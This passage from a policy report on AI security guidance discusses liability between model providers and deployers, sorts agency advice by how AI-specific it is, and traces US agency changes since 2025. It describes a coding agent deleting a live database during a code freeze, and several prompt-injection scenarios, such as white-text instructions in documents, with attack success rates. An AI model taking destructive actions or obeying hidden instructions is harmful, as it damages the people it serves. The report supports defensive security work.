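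ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a May 2026 version of OpenAI's business terms. In it, OpenAI does not guarantee that its services will meet the customer's requirements or that it will correct defects. In another quoted clause, OpenAI excludes liability for customers' content and third-party content.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API and related tools, and a British insurer agreeing to them would contract with Anthropic's Irish company. According to ConductAtlas, the terms limit direct damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude compensation for lost profits or data. The limit doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover certain claims by others. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes a similar 12-month limit at OpenAI, but software wrote that summary without human review, so it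 is worth confirming the limit in the contract.

Suppose the insurer pays its supplier £3,000 a month and the contract limits the supplier's liability to 12 months' fees. The white-text attack in the earlier example cost the insurer £224,000 in a week. Even if the supplier were at fault, the insurer could recover at most £36,000 and would have to bear the other £188,000. It would probably recover nothing, because the malicious instruction arrived in the insurer's own input.

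Under these clauses, a supplier can still follow the 2023 rule by training its models to resist attacks and publishing their weaknesses, while refusing to pay for customers' losses. But the clauses reduce its financial incentive to do so, so its main remaining incentives are to protect its reputation and keep its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both contributed to the 2023 guidelines, but contributing didn't commit them to anything.

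Contracts also pass duties down the supply chain. ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* points out that a company building on another's model must obey the model provider's terms and make sure its own customers don't violate them. The insurer would therefore owe its supplier enforceable duties, while most of what the agencies want the supplier to do for the insurer would remain voluntary.

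### Hard cases

The hospital group that downloaded an open-weight model has no contract to negotiate. The 2023 rule makes no exception for free products, so the developer should still explain the model's risks and how to use it securely. It can do this with little effort by publishing one threat model for all users. The NSA and its partners advise caution with models whose developers give no assurances about the training data, but don't say what caution involves or when to reject a model.

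CoSAI assigns full responsibility for a model's safety and security to organisations that run it themselves. This is reasonable for what happens after the download. If a hospital runs the model, for example, the developer can't repair or disconnect that copy. It is less reasonable to hold the hospital responsible for a weakness that the developer knew about and concealed. The hospital also needs someone to watch for new versions and warnings, since the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model.

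Responsibility becomes harder to trace when the hospital trains the model further on its own notes. Suppose the original model follows hidden instructions in 4 of 200 test letters, and the retrained one follows them in 30. The NSA and its partners ask for thorough tests after any modification, which would reveal the 30 failures, but the hospital would also need to test the original model to learn that 26 of them are new. The hospital should be responsible for the increase, and the developer for disclosing the original weakness and warning that further training might make it worse.

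Retraining the model also brings the hospital closer to being a provider under the 2023 definition, because the hospital has developed part of the system and puts it into service itself. Its doctors would then be the users it has to warn. If the hospital instead uploaded its notes to an AI company that trained and hosted the model, the company would be better placed to run both tests. For such services, CoSAI makes the model's developer accountable for fine-tuning, although the customer's application developer does part of the work.

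A prompt injection can also arrive in a deployer's own documents. For example, an insurer may store its own claims files, but one could contain a repair estimate in which a dishonest garage has hidden instructions in white text. Under OpenAI's terms, that estimate is the input of the insurer, as OpenAI's customer. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that several parties share the defence, with developers designing agents to account for how far each source can be trusted, developers and vendors adding filters, and vendors and operators limiting what agents can do.

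The insurer should carry most of the responsibility for the consequences because it decided which documents the model reads and which payments can result. It can't inspect every sentence of every estimate, but it can block payments above £500. The AI company should tell the insurer how often such attacks succeed. If 200 malicious estimates arrive in a month and each could trigger a £500 payment, a success rate of 1% would cost £1,000 and a rate of 20% would cost £20,000. The insurer might accept the first loss, but the second would justify having a person approve every payment.

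Small firms have the least influence over their suppliers. A start-up with three engineers can ask a large AI company for audit rights, as NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend, but it has little to offer in return. It would also struggle to follow CoSAI's plan, which gives organisations one month, after 30 days of planning, to put responsibility tables into their suppliers' contracts and set up a committee with six roles.

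Published evidence would help such firms more than individual negotiations. CoSAI suggests that every model developer provide at least a description of the model, information about its training data, the results of simulated attacks and a list of components. A supplier with 10,000 customers could prepare this once, but could hardly let each customer audit it. The start-up could then use the published evidence to compare suppliers. If none of them published enough, the start-up could still keep the model away from sensitive data and payments.

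### The cases for provider duty and deployer duty

The case for holding providers responsible is much like the general argument for secure by design. The developer knows the model best, and one improvement can protect every customer. If providers could meet that responsibility by issuing a warning, they would have less reason to look for a fix.

A good argument against unlimited liability for providers is that they don't know what their customers will do with a model. One customer may use it to write birthday poems and another to approve payments. A provider liable for every outcome might forbid the riskier uses, or raise prices for low-risk customers to cover them. But this doesn't excuse a provider from disclosing weaknesses that affect all its customers.

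Supporters of holding deployers responsible can argue that the damage depends mainly on what the AI system can access, which the deployer controls. No model developer can stop a bank from connecting a chatbot to its payment system. The deployer also gains from the connection, and would have less reason to be careful if somebody else paid for its mistakes.

A deployer can control access sensibly only if it knows how the model is likely to fail. An insurer that deploys an AI assistant, for example, can test it, but the provider sees attacks on many customers and can notice a new kind of attack sooner. Small deployers may not be able to test at all.

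Providers and deployers both have security duties, but neither is responsible for everything. The most workable division makes providers responsible for the model's resistance to attack and for accurate information about its weaknesses, and makes deployers responsible for what the model can access and do. The 2023 rule supports this division, and the later documents add detailed duties for deployers. The provider's duties depend more on goodwill, because a deployer can restrict a model's access immediately but can't make a reluctant provider disclose its test results.

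## How much of the advice is specific to AI

Much of the joint guidance would be familiar to an IT department that has never run an AI system. Restricting what a program can access, for example, is an old idea in computer security. A company that already follows good general security advice needs to know what it has to add for AI.

### Three classes of advice

One way to sort the advice is to imagine replacing the model with a program whose rules people wrote by hand:

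- General advice would stay the same. Staff should use multi-factor authentication whether or not the system behind the login contains a model.
- Applied advice would keep the same action but need a different object or threat. A company without model weights to encrypt would still encrypt its customer database.
- AI-specific advice would lose its purpose, because it exists only because the system learns from data or takes instructions in ordinary language. Nobody can look for inputs unlike the training data if there is no training data.

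Some measures are hard to classify as AI-specific or general. Software testers have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program odd inputs until something breaks, and adversarial testing of a model looks similar. But fuzzing finds code that does something its programmers didn't intend, whereas the toy spam filter let the lottery email through even though it added up its weights correctly. This report therefore counts adversarial testing as AI-specific.

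Cleaning input to reduce prompt injection counts as applied because web developers also clean input, although this protects a language model much less well. Differential privacy is also applied, because statisticians can use it to publish simple counts. Watching for users who extract training data through repeated queries is applied too, because an ordinary database can leak secrets through repeated queries. Checks for data drift are the closest call, but they count as AI-specific. Hand-written spam rules also go out of date, but they have no equivalent to comparing today's inputs with the training data.

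### Sorting the 2023 guidelines

The totals below are this reference's own count. Each of the 17 guidelines is counted once, based on its heading and first recommendation. A guideline counts as applied only if it concerns the choice of AI, a model, its data or prompts, or a threat unique to AI. Mentioning an "AI system" is not enough, because then no guideline would count as general. The supply chain guideline counts as applied because an AI supply chain delivers models and data. The last column lists AI-specific measures from anywhere in the guideline.

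| Guideline | Main request | AI-specific measures included |
|---|---|---|
| Raise staff awareness | Applied | None |
| Model the threats | Applied | None |
| Design for security | Applied | Guardrails around the model's outputs |
| Select the AI model | AI-specific | Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks |
| Secure the supply chain | Applied | None |
| Track and protect assets | Applied | None |
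| Document data, models and prompts | Applied | None |
| Manage technical debt | General | None |
| Secure the infrastructure | General | None |
| Protect the model | Applied | None |
| Prepare for incidents | General | None |
| Release AI responsibly | Applied | Red teaming of the model |
| Make safe use easy | General | None |
| Monitor behaviour | Applied | Checks for data drift |
| Monitor inputs | Applied | Detection of adversarial inputs and inputs unlike the training data |
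| Update securely | General | None |
| Share lessons | General | None |

Of the 17 guidelines, six are general, ten are applied and one is AI-specific. Five include at least one AI-specific measure. The AI-specific share is therefore 6% if only each guideline's main request counts, or 29% if any AI-specific measure is enough.

The agencies could have included more advice specific to AI. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) warns that a company can help attackers by naming the public model it used to build its own. Attackers can develop an attack on the public model and then use it on the company's version, which shares many of its properties. The 2023 guidelines ask providers not to reveal unnecessary detail, but don't mention this attack.

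### Sorting the 2024 recommendations

The 2024 deployment guidance consists mostly of bulleted recommendations, and the total count is 46. This includes every bullet, indented or not, and the unbulleted paragraph on user training. It leaves out the introductions and the closing summary, which largely repeats earlier advice. Otherwise, the counting rule is the same as for 2023.

| Part of the 2024 guidance | General | Applied | AI-specific |
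|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Architecture | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Configuration | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Network protection | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Validation of the system | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| APIs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Monitoring of the model | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Model weights | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Access controls | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User training | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Audits and penetration tests | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logging and alerts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
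| Updates | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backups | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure deletion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **18** | **1** |

The one AI-specific recommendation is to test the model for robustness, accuracy and vulnerabilities after any modification, for example with adversarial testing. A reader who regards this as a kind of fuzzing, which is also used on conventional software, would count none. One general recommendation, on logging, also mentions data drift. Other people sorting the list would probably move several items between the general and applied categories, but they would be very unlikely to find more than a handful that are AI-specific.

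The document supports this result. NSA and its partners write that "AI systems are software systems", and they link much of their advice to CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices recommended to all organisations, whether or not they use AI. The text contains 23 references to 15 different goals, in 19 places. Sixteen of the 46 recommendations include at least one of these references.

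Four of the tagged recommendations are applied ones. For instance, the agencies link encrypting and isolating model weights to the general goal of securing sensitive data. The recommendations on adversarial testing and on cleaning input against prompt injection have no tag. A missing tag is weak evidence by itself that a recommendation is specific to AI, because version control is an ordinary software practice and has no tag either.

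By the same test, more of the 2025 data guidance is specific to AI, because it covers data poisoning and drift at length. The 2026 agent guidance, however, again relies mainly on identities, permissions and human approval.

### The complaint that the guidance is common sense

The count supports part of an early criticism. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) found the 2023 guidelines full of common sense and called them the "barest of outlines" of what technology managers need to do. But it also said a reminder of the basics was worthwhile, and suggested that companies use the text to write their own security plans and teach newcomers.

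A stronger reply is that attackers usually get into AI systems through ordinary weaknesses, so most organisations need ordinary security advice. The best-known figures come from IBM's yearly survey of organisations that have suffered a data breach. The 2026 report, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled*, covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach of AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and mistakes in the cloud settings of AI workloads (27%).

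The previous year's survey supports the same conclusion. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) found that 13% of organisations had breaches involving AI, most often through compromised apps, APIs or plug-ins. General and applied advice covers these causes well.

The survey has limits, though. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the 2026 share at 21%, which is about 126 organisations. If the 27% refers to those, each leading cause accounts for about 34 cases. The survey covered only organisations that had a breach, and IBM sells security products.

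IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. But only 40% of all organisations surveyed said they used access controls on AI models and data, so most lacked them whether or not anyone had attacked their AI. The share of breaches that better access controls would have prevented is therefore lower than 92%.

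IBM's data also give some support to AI-specific advice. The costliest incidents involving AI were theft of training data through model inversion, which cost an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Less common attacks can still deserve attention if they do more damage, although averages for single types of attack may rest on very few cases.

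### What went wrong with AI agents

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 incidents with AI agents from reports that first appeared between January 2025 and October 2026. They kept the 199 that they could verify and that met their criteria, one of which was that an action the agent chose had caused the harm. The largest group is 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 of which were prompt injections. In another 72 cases, an agent did harm in actual use. Sixty-two of these had no attacker, and only two were prompt injections.

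Most of the 72 were thus accidents rather than break-ins, so they support the reply only indirectly. But ordinary precautions would have helped with many of them. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to the incident report, the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. Keeping test and live systems apart is standard advice for human programmers too.

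Wang and colleagues tested such explanations by rebuilding incidents offline in two versions, with and without the reported cause. For Replit, the tests shared the live database in the first version and had a temporary one in the second. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one. Across all 108 rebuilt cases, the five models tested caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1% of runs without it.

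One remedy was specific to AI. After each tool's output, the researchers added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database. This reduced harm for all five models, and to 2% for one of them. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm was between 83% and 98%. Such a warning works only on a program that can follow plain-language advice, and none of the 63 items in the two counts includes anything like it. Separating the databases is still more dependable, because it works even if the agent ignores every warning.

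Both the survey and the catalogue probably miss some prompt injections, which can be harder to notice than a deleted database because an agent that follows a hidden instruction may leave no sign. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no clue. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times. So two cases in 72 is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how often prompt injection does harm.

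### When the flaw is in the model

The opposite worry is that ordinary methods fail against weaknesses in the model itself. David C, an NCSC technical director, made this case in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He was writing for security professionals, many of whom, in his experience, assume that the two attacks are alike and will have similar fixes.

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark some text as data, train the model to prioritise their instructions, or try to detect attacks. David C argues that all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable.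 He is particularly wary of filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

He prefers to treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy in older software, but with a language model they can only make the misuse rarer and less harmful. He recommends limiting the system's actions with ordinary code and logging failed tool calls, since attackers often need several tries. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a task if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

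He recommends that a model which reads someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. In the earlier example, the garage can submit a repair estimate to the insurer but can't approve a payment. After the claims assistant reads the garage's PDF, it shouldn't be able to approve one either, whatever the white text says. This is ordinary access control, but only a program that might follow instructions in the text it reads needs it. The assistant could still recommend a payment but never make one, which is stricter than the £500 limit.

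Research since then supports his caution. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, all 13 leading models were vulnerable, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate is not safe against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 at a 0.5% success rate would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The participants knew more about each agent's task than a real attacker normally would, so the researchers treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

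Newer models resist the attacks from that competition much better, and fewer than 1% of those attacks succeed against some models. However, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that this progress doesn't hold against a stronger automated attacker. They tested seven models from Google and other developers in 100 scenarios each. The most robust, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacker in 66 scenarios. The next best resisted in ten, and the three open-weight models in one each.

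These figures are for the models alone, because the researchers had switched off the extra protections that normally surround Google's models. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and a model might have refused something obviously malicious. The results still show that a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defenders should combine several layers of protection rather than rely only on training the model.

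The NCSC had already warned in its 2022 principles that many defences from research may be imperfect or untested outside it. It suggested the ordinary security measure of using components without machine learning to restrict a model's effect on the rest of the system. It added that such restrictions may make the model less useful. For example, an insurer's assistant is safer if it can't make payments, but the insurer then has to employ people to make them.

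### The AI-specific share and the value of the guidance

The guidance can be useful even if little of it is specific to AI, since much of the damage has ordinary causes and ordinary controls can limit attacks that nobody knows how to prevent. Explaining how familiar advice applies to AI can also help. An IT department that encrypts every customer record may not have thought to protect a chatbot's prompts or to treat a downloaded model as untrusted code.

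The share also depends on how the agencies divided their text. The 2024 guidance has eight bullets on governance and one on adversarial testing. If the agencies had split the testing bullet into five, the AI-specific share would have risen from 2% (1 of 46) to 10% (5 of 50), even though they would have been asking for the same things. Counting items also weights a reminder to mention security in contracts the same as a testing programme that might occupy specialists for months.

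The low share of AI-specific advice matters most to organisations whose general security is already good. A bank with strong access controls, separate test systems and a practised incident team has dealt with many of the ordinary causes, so a larger part of its remaining risk lies in the model. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) similarly divide the ten main threats to agents listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice. They trace some to traditional software security, such as flaws that let attackers run their own code, and others to causes outside the application, such as dishonest staff. They argue that every threat that targets the agent's own behaviour stems from prompt injection or from poisoning of the agent's memory and context.

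The 2023 and 2024 documents give the bank little help with those threats. They recommend testing the model against attacks but don't specify which attacks to try. This gap matters less for the hospital group in the earlier example. Until the group has installed its updates and restricted connections to its model server, following the general advice will probably protect its patients' data more than a better adversarial test would.

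## US agency guidance since the change of administration in 2025

Before Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, US agencies had led or co-led two of the three main joint documents on AI. The earlier documents remain in use and new ones have appeared, but CISA has lost about a third of its staff and the government's priorities have shifted. Advice such as installing updates stays useful for years, but agencies need to keep track of attacks against AI models and revise their advice as those attacks change.

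### The older texts

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) says he also signed an order that month to reverse "harmful Biden Administration AI policies". Neither step cancelled the joint guidance. The 2023 guidelines complemented Biden's order, but their standing comes from the agencies that signed them, and the British NCSC publishes the main text.

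More than a year after the repeal, US agencies still referred readers to the older advice. For example, they co-signed the supply chain guidance, which lists the 2024 deployment guidance as further reading. Several countries publish each joint document, so deleting the US copy would not take it out of use.

In 2023 the NCSC promised that it and CISA would review the guidelines regularly, but the agencies seem to have published new documents instead of revising the old ones. Readers who want current advice on AI agents, for example, have to know that a separate document exists.

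On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a search of US government websites for only one of the terms could miss relevant guidance. By the next day NIST had changed the title of its general page on AI, first published nine years earlier, to *Super intelligence* (2017). Older documents may keep their names. DiMolfetta and Heckman report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026) that the department's instructions to its staff exempt legal language and historical records, but those instructions don't apply to CISA or the NSA.

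### New documents and who led them

The first three joint documents came out between November 2023 and April 2024, and no others followed before Biden left office in January 2025. The six main ones since Trump took office appeared within 16 months. The series continued under the new administration, but the US role in it changed.

| Date | Subject | Lead | US part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Cyber risks of AI | ANSSI (France) | Not among the co-signatories |
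| May 2025 | Data security | NSA's AI centre | Lead |
| December 2025 | Industrial control systems | CISA and ASD (Australia) | Joint lead |
| March 2026 | Supply chain | ASD | Co-signatory |
| May 2026 | AI agents | ASD | Co-signatory |
| May 2026 | Software bill of materials | G7 working group; Italy and Germany negotiated the text | Participant |

US agencies led or co-led four of the six main documents from November 2023 to December 2025, and none of the three from 2026. If each document had a two-in-three chance of an American lead, three in a row without one would happen about 4% of the time (⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓). This figure overstates the evidence for a change, because the dividing line was chosen after the results were known. The lack of US leads in 2026 could also have ordinary explanations. The supply chain guidance expanded a text that Australia had already written, and a G7 working group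 divides work in its own way.

US agencies continued to issue guidance without foreign partners. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department issued voluntary guidance for AI developers' test environments, as Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The 2026 warning about Chinese companies copying American models and CISA's July advice to federal agencies on open-source software also had no foreign partners. Agencies can agree on a domestic document more quickly, but it lacks the broad endorsement that helps companies selling in several countries.

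### Staff cuts and new duties at CISA

The Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). At the time, the agency had been without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and the White House was proposing to cut its budget by another $700 million. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes much of what the administration does, called CISA "in tatters". But a trade press article, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, October 2026), also described an agency still recovering from major workforce cuts.

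With a third fewer people, each remaining employee would have one and a half times as much work even if the total had stayed the same, and it has grown. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance on defending federal civilian networks. CISA also had to help local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

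The order put the Treasury in charge of setting up, with help from CISA and the NSA, a clearinghouse in which government and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle and named CISA as a partner. Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that officials were also considering whether CISA should scan federal networks with Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds unknown software flaws.

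These assignments are evidence that the White House has not abandoned CISA, but they don't show that CISA can carry them out. Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser quoted in IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), doubted that enough capacity remained to build programmes that are "operationally effective rather than simply administratively complete". An agency can publish guidance on time and still have no staff left to answer readers' questions or find out whether the advice worked.

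### The NSA and the Commerce Department's institute

The NSA lost its leaders but, as the Brennan Center notes, largely escaped steep cuts. Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025. Seven weeks later the NSA's AI centre published the data guidance. Staff had probably written most of it before the dismissal, so its publication shows only that the new leadership allowed it. The centre still exists under its new name and took part in the October 2026 guidance.

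The June order also gave the NSA, whose earlier documents explained how to protect a model, the job of measuring how much damage a model could help an attacker do. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and others, which models are capable enough in cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

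The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. Under that name, the institute chaired a task force on testing the national security risks of AI, and NIST listed the NSA and CISA among the initial members. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Johnson, by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

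The new names don't show how much influence the institute has. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the institute had no role in the June order, and that a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about this. The order names NIST, the institute's parent body, only as one of several offices to consult on model testing. Four months later, the institute was working with CISA and the NSA on the October guidance. It seems to have lost its central position but is still involved.

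### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

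Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. CISA was still absent a month later. Experts told Geller, for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026), that the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA already advises those operators, so a task force that starts afresh may have to duplicate those relationships.

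CISA's absence from the public announcements suggests that it isn't setting the agenda, though it may still be involved in the work. Only three months earlier, the White House had presented it as a partner in Gold Eagle. CISA co-led the international effort on AI security in 2023, but in 2026 the president gave the coordinating role to the head of the intelligence agencies.

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to do its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The joint documents could contribute to the first and third areas, but it is unclear whether the advisers will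 use them.

In November the group discussed how to get critical sectors to report cyberattacks carried out with AI. Constantin reported in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) that the law supporting the sharing of such information between companies and the government was due to expire the following month. Without that law, companies that fear lawsuits may report less, which would leave agencies with fewer real incidents on which to base their advice.

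### Secure by design in official language

The White House continued to use the phrase "secure by design" after the change of administration. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a section titled "Promote Secure-By-Design AI Technologies and Applications", which warns of data poisoning and other adversarial inputs. The plan also calls for the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to give companies guidance on AI-specific vulnerabilities.

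However, "secure by design" has a narrower meaning in the plan than it had in 2023, when CISA and its partners wanted makers of technology to take responsibility for all their customers' security. The plan's section on secure by design mainly covers AI that the government relies on, especially for national security, and assigns most of the work to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department. A bank or hospital could benefit if suppliers sold it the same products, but the plan doesn't require them to.

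The June 2026 order doesn't use the phrase "secure by design". Its clearinghouse speeds up fixes for software already in use, whereas secure by design is about preventing flaws. The two approaches are compatible, and even a perfect design rule for new products would leave decades of old code to repair. But the order gives software makers no new duty to prevent flaws, so their customers still bear the burden of installing fixes.

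CISA may be pursuing part of the old aim in different terms. Its October strategy is called "CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail". In a memo of 2 November, acting director Nick Andersen listed reducing systemic vulnerabilities among the agency's goals (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). This could mean pressing makers to eliminate common flaws or helping operators to patch them.

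### The term "super intelligence"

Trump's renaming order covers websites, reports, policy documents and official letters, but not the wording of laws. It uses the definition in an existing law, which describes artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition includes even a spam filter that learns from examples. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes both the order and the law.

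Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, has promoted the term himself. On 13 November a reporter asked him whether AI might have caused a failure that grounded flights nationwide, and Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here". Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that Mullin almost seemed to be joking. Other departments still mix the terms. Giella found that the State Department calls one programme its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" but writes "AI" four times on the same page.

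California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", which America's allies also use. Future joint documents will have to settle on one term or explain both. For example, CISA's alert of 30 November 2026, to which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contributed, uses the term "super intelligence (SI) agents", but the Canadian advisory it recommends has "ai-enabled tools" in its title. The inconsistency is mostly a nuisance, though a small company could wrongly conclude that advice on "super intelligence" doesn't apply to its chatbot.

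### From protecting AI to defending against attackers who use it

In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software flaws. In their June statement, the Five Eyes agencies urged governments and businesses to prepare quickly for hackers who use such models, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. The statement was mainly about the risks to an organisation from other people's AI, whereas the May guidance on AI agents had been about the risks from its own.

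By November CISA was describing actual break-ins. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving AI-agent toolkits at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It asks organisations to take ten steps, including removing systems from the internet where possible, watching for sudden bursts of activity and rehearsing their response.

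At least five of the ten steps also appear in the 2024 deployment guidance: installing updates promptly, using phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, limiting privileges, dividing networks and protecting logs. The hospital group in the earlier example could make its model server safer by following the November alert. The change of subject therefore does little harm to the advice on general measures. But none of the ten steps would reveal a poisoned model or make a model less likely to obey an instruction hidden in a letter. If agencies put all their effort into defending against attackers who use AI, the advice on those weaknesses would fall behind.

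US agencies were still co-signing guidance on protecting AI in May 2026, and their October guidance is also about securing AI systems. Britain's NCSC published its own alert on agentic attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which CISA recommends alongside the Canadian advisory. Three governments with different leaders responded to the same attacks in the same way, which suggests that the shift in emphasis is mostly due to the attacks rather than the change of president.

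The purpose of American policy on protecting AI has also changed. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to guard advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) adds that AI systems in military and intelligence use should be robust and controllable. The 2023 guidelines were meant to protect everyone who depends on an AI system, whereas the memorandum treats the most capable models as national assets. It may therefore do little to protect an insurer whose claims assistant runs on an ordinary model.

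### Continuity or decline

Those who see continuity can point to the agencies' ongoing work with allies. Canada contributed to CISA's alert in November 2026, and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain joined CISA and the NSA in July on advice about reporting vulnerabilities. CISA also co-led the December 2025 principles on industrial plants, 25 pages of technical advice negotiated with six other countries, when its staff cuts were already well under way. An agency that no longer functioned would be unlikely to have managed that or kept its partners' trust for another year.

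The case for decline is that signing a document takes far fewer experts than researching and drafting one. An agency short of experts would therefore keep signing joint documents as often as before but lead fewer of them, as the US agencies did in 2026. The damage may also take time to appear, since a document published this year can draw on the work of people who left last year.

The evidence supports continuity in the guidance texts and in US participation, but also a loss of capacity at CISA. It is too thin to show that this loss has made the guidance worse. The lack of an American lead on three documents could be chance, and the quality of a text is hard to judge without knowing who wrote which part. The NSA's record is steadier, though its new work on testing models will compete for the same specialists.

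The joint series has become less dependent on the United States, because Australia has shown that it can lead while the US agencies sign. This protects the series against further cuts in Washington. But Australian leadership doesn't replace CISA's role in 2023, when it represented the US government and most of the companies that contributed to the guidelines were based in the United States.

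## How the guidance enters standards, contracts and law

The agencies can't make companies follow the joint guidance, but other bodies can copy parts of it into texts that carry more weight. This kind of influence has four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- a text cites the guidance
- it borrows the structure, such as headings or life-cycle stages
- it borrows wording too closely for coincidence
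- it turns a request into a duty that somebody can enforce.

A high grade doesn't show that any organisation follows the new text. Copying the guidelines' wording is also easy, because the UK NCSC released the 2023 guidelines under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

### The British code of practice

The guidelines' best-documented influence is on a British code of practice. The UK government published a draft in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, which describes the draft as "based on" the 2023 guidelines. Eight of the draft's 12 principles had the same titles as individual guidelines, and it reproduced some passages almost unchanged, such as the list of points to consider when choosing a model.

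The UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) reports that 80% of the 116 responses to the main question supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Each response counted once, even if it came from a trade body representing many members. techUK (2024), a British technology trade body, reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. Of the 11% who opposed the plan, some thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted mandatory requirements immediately.

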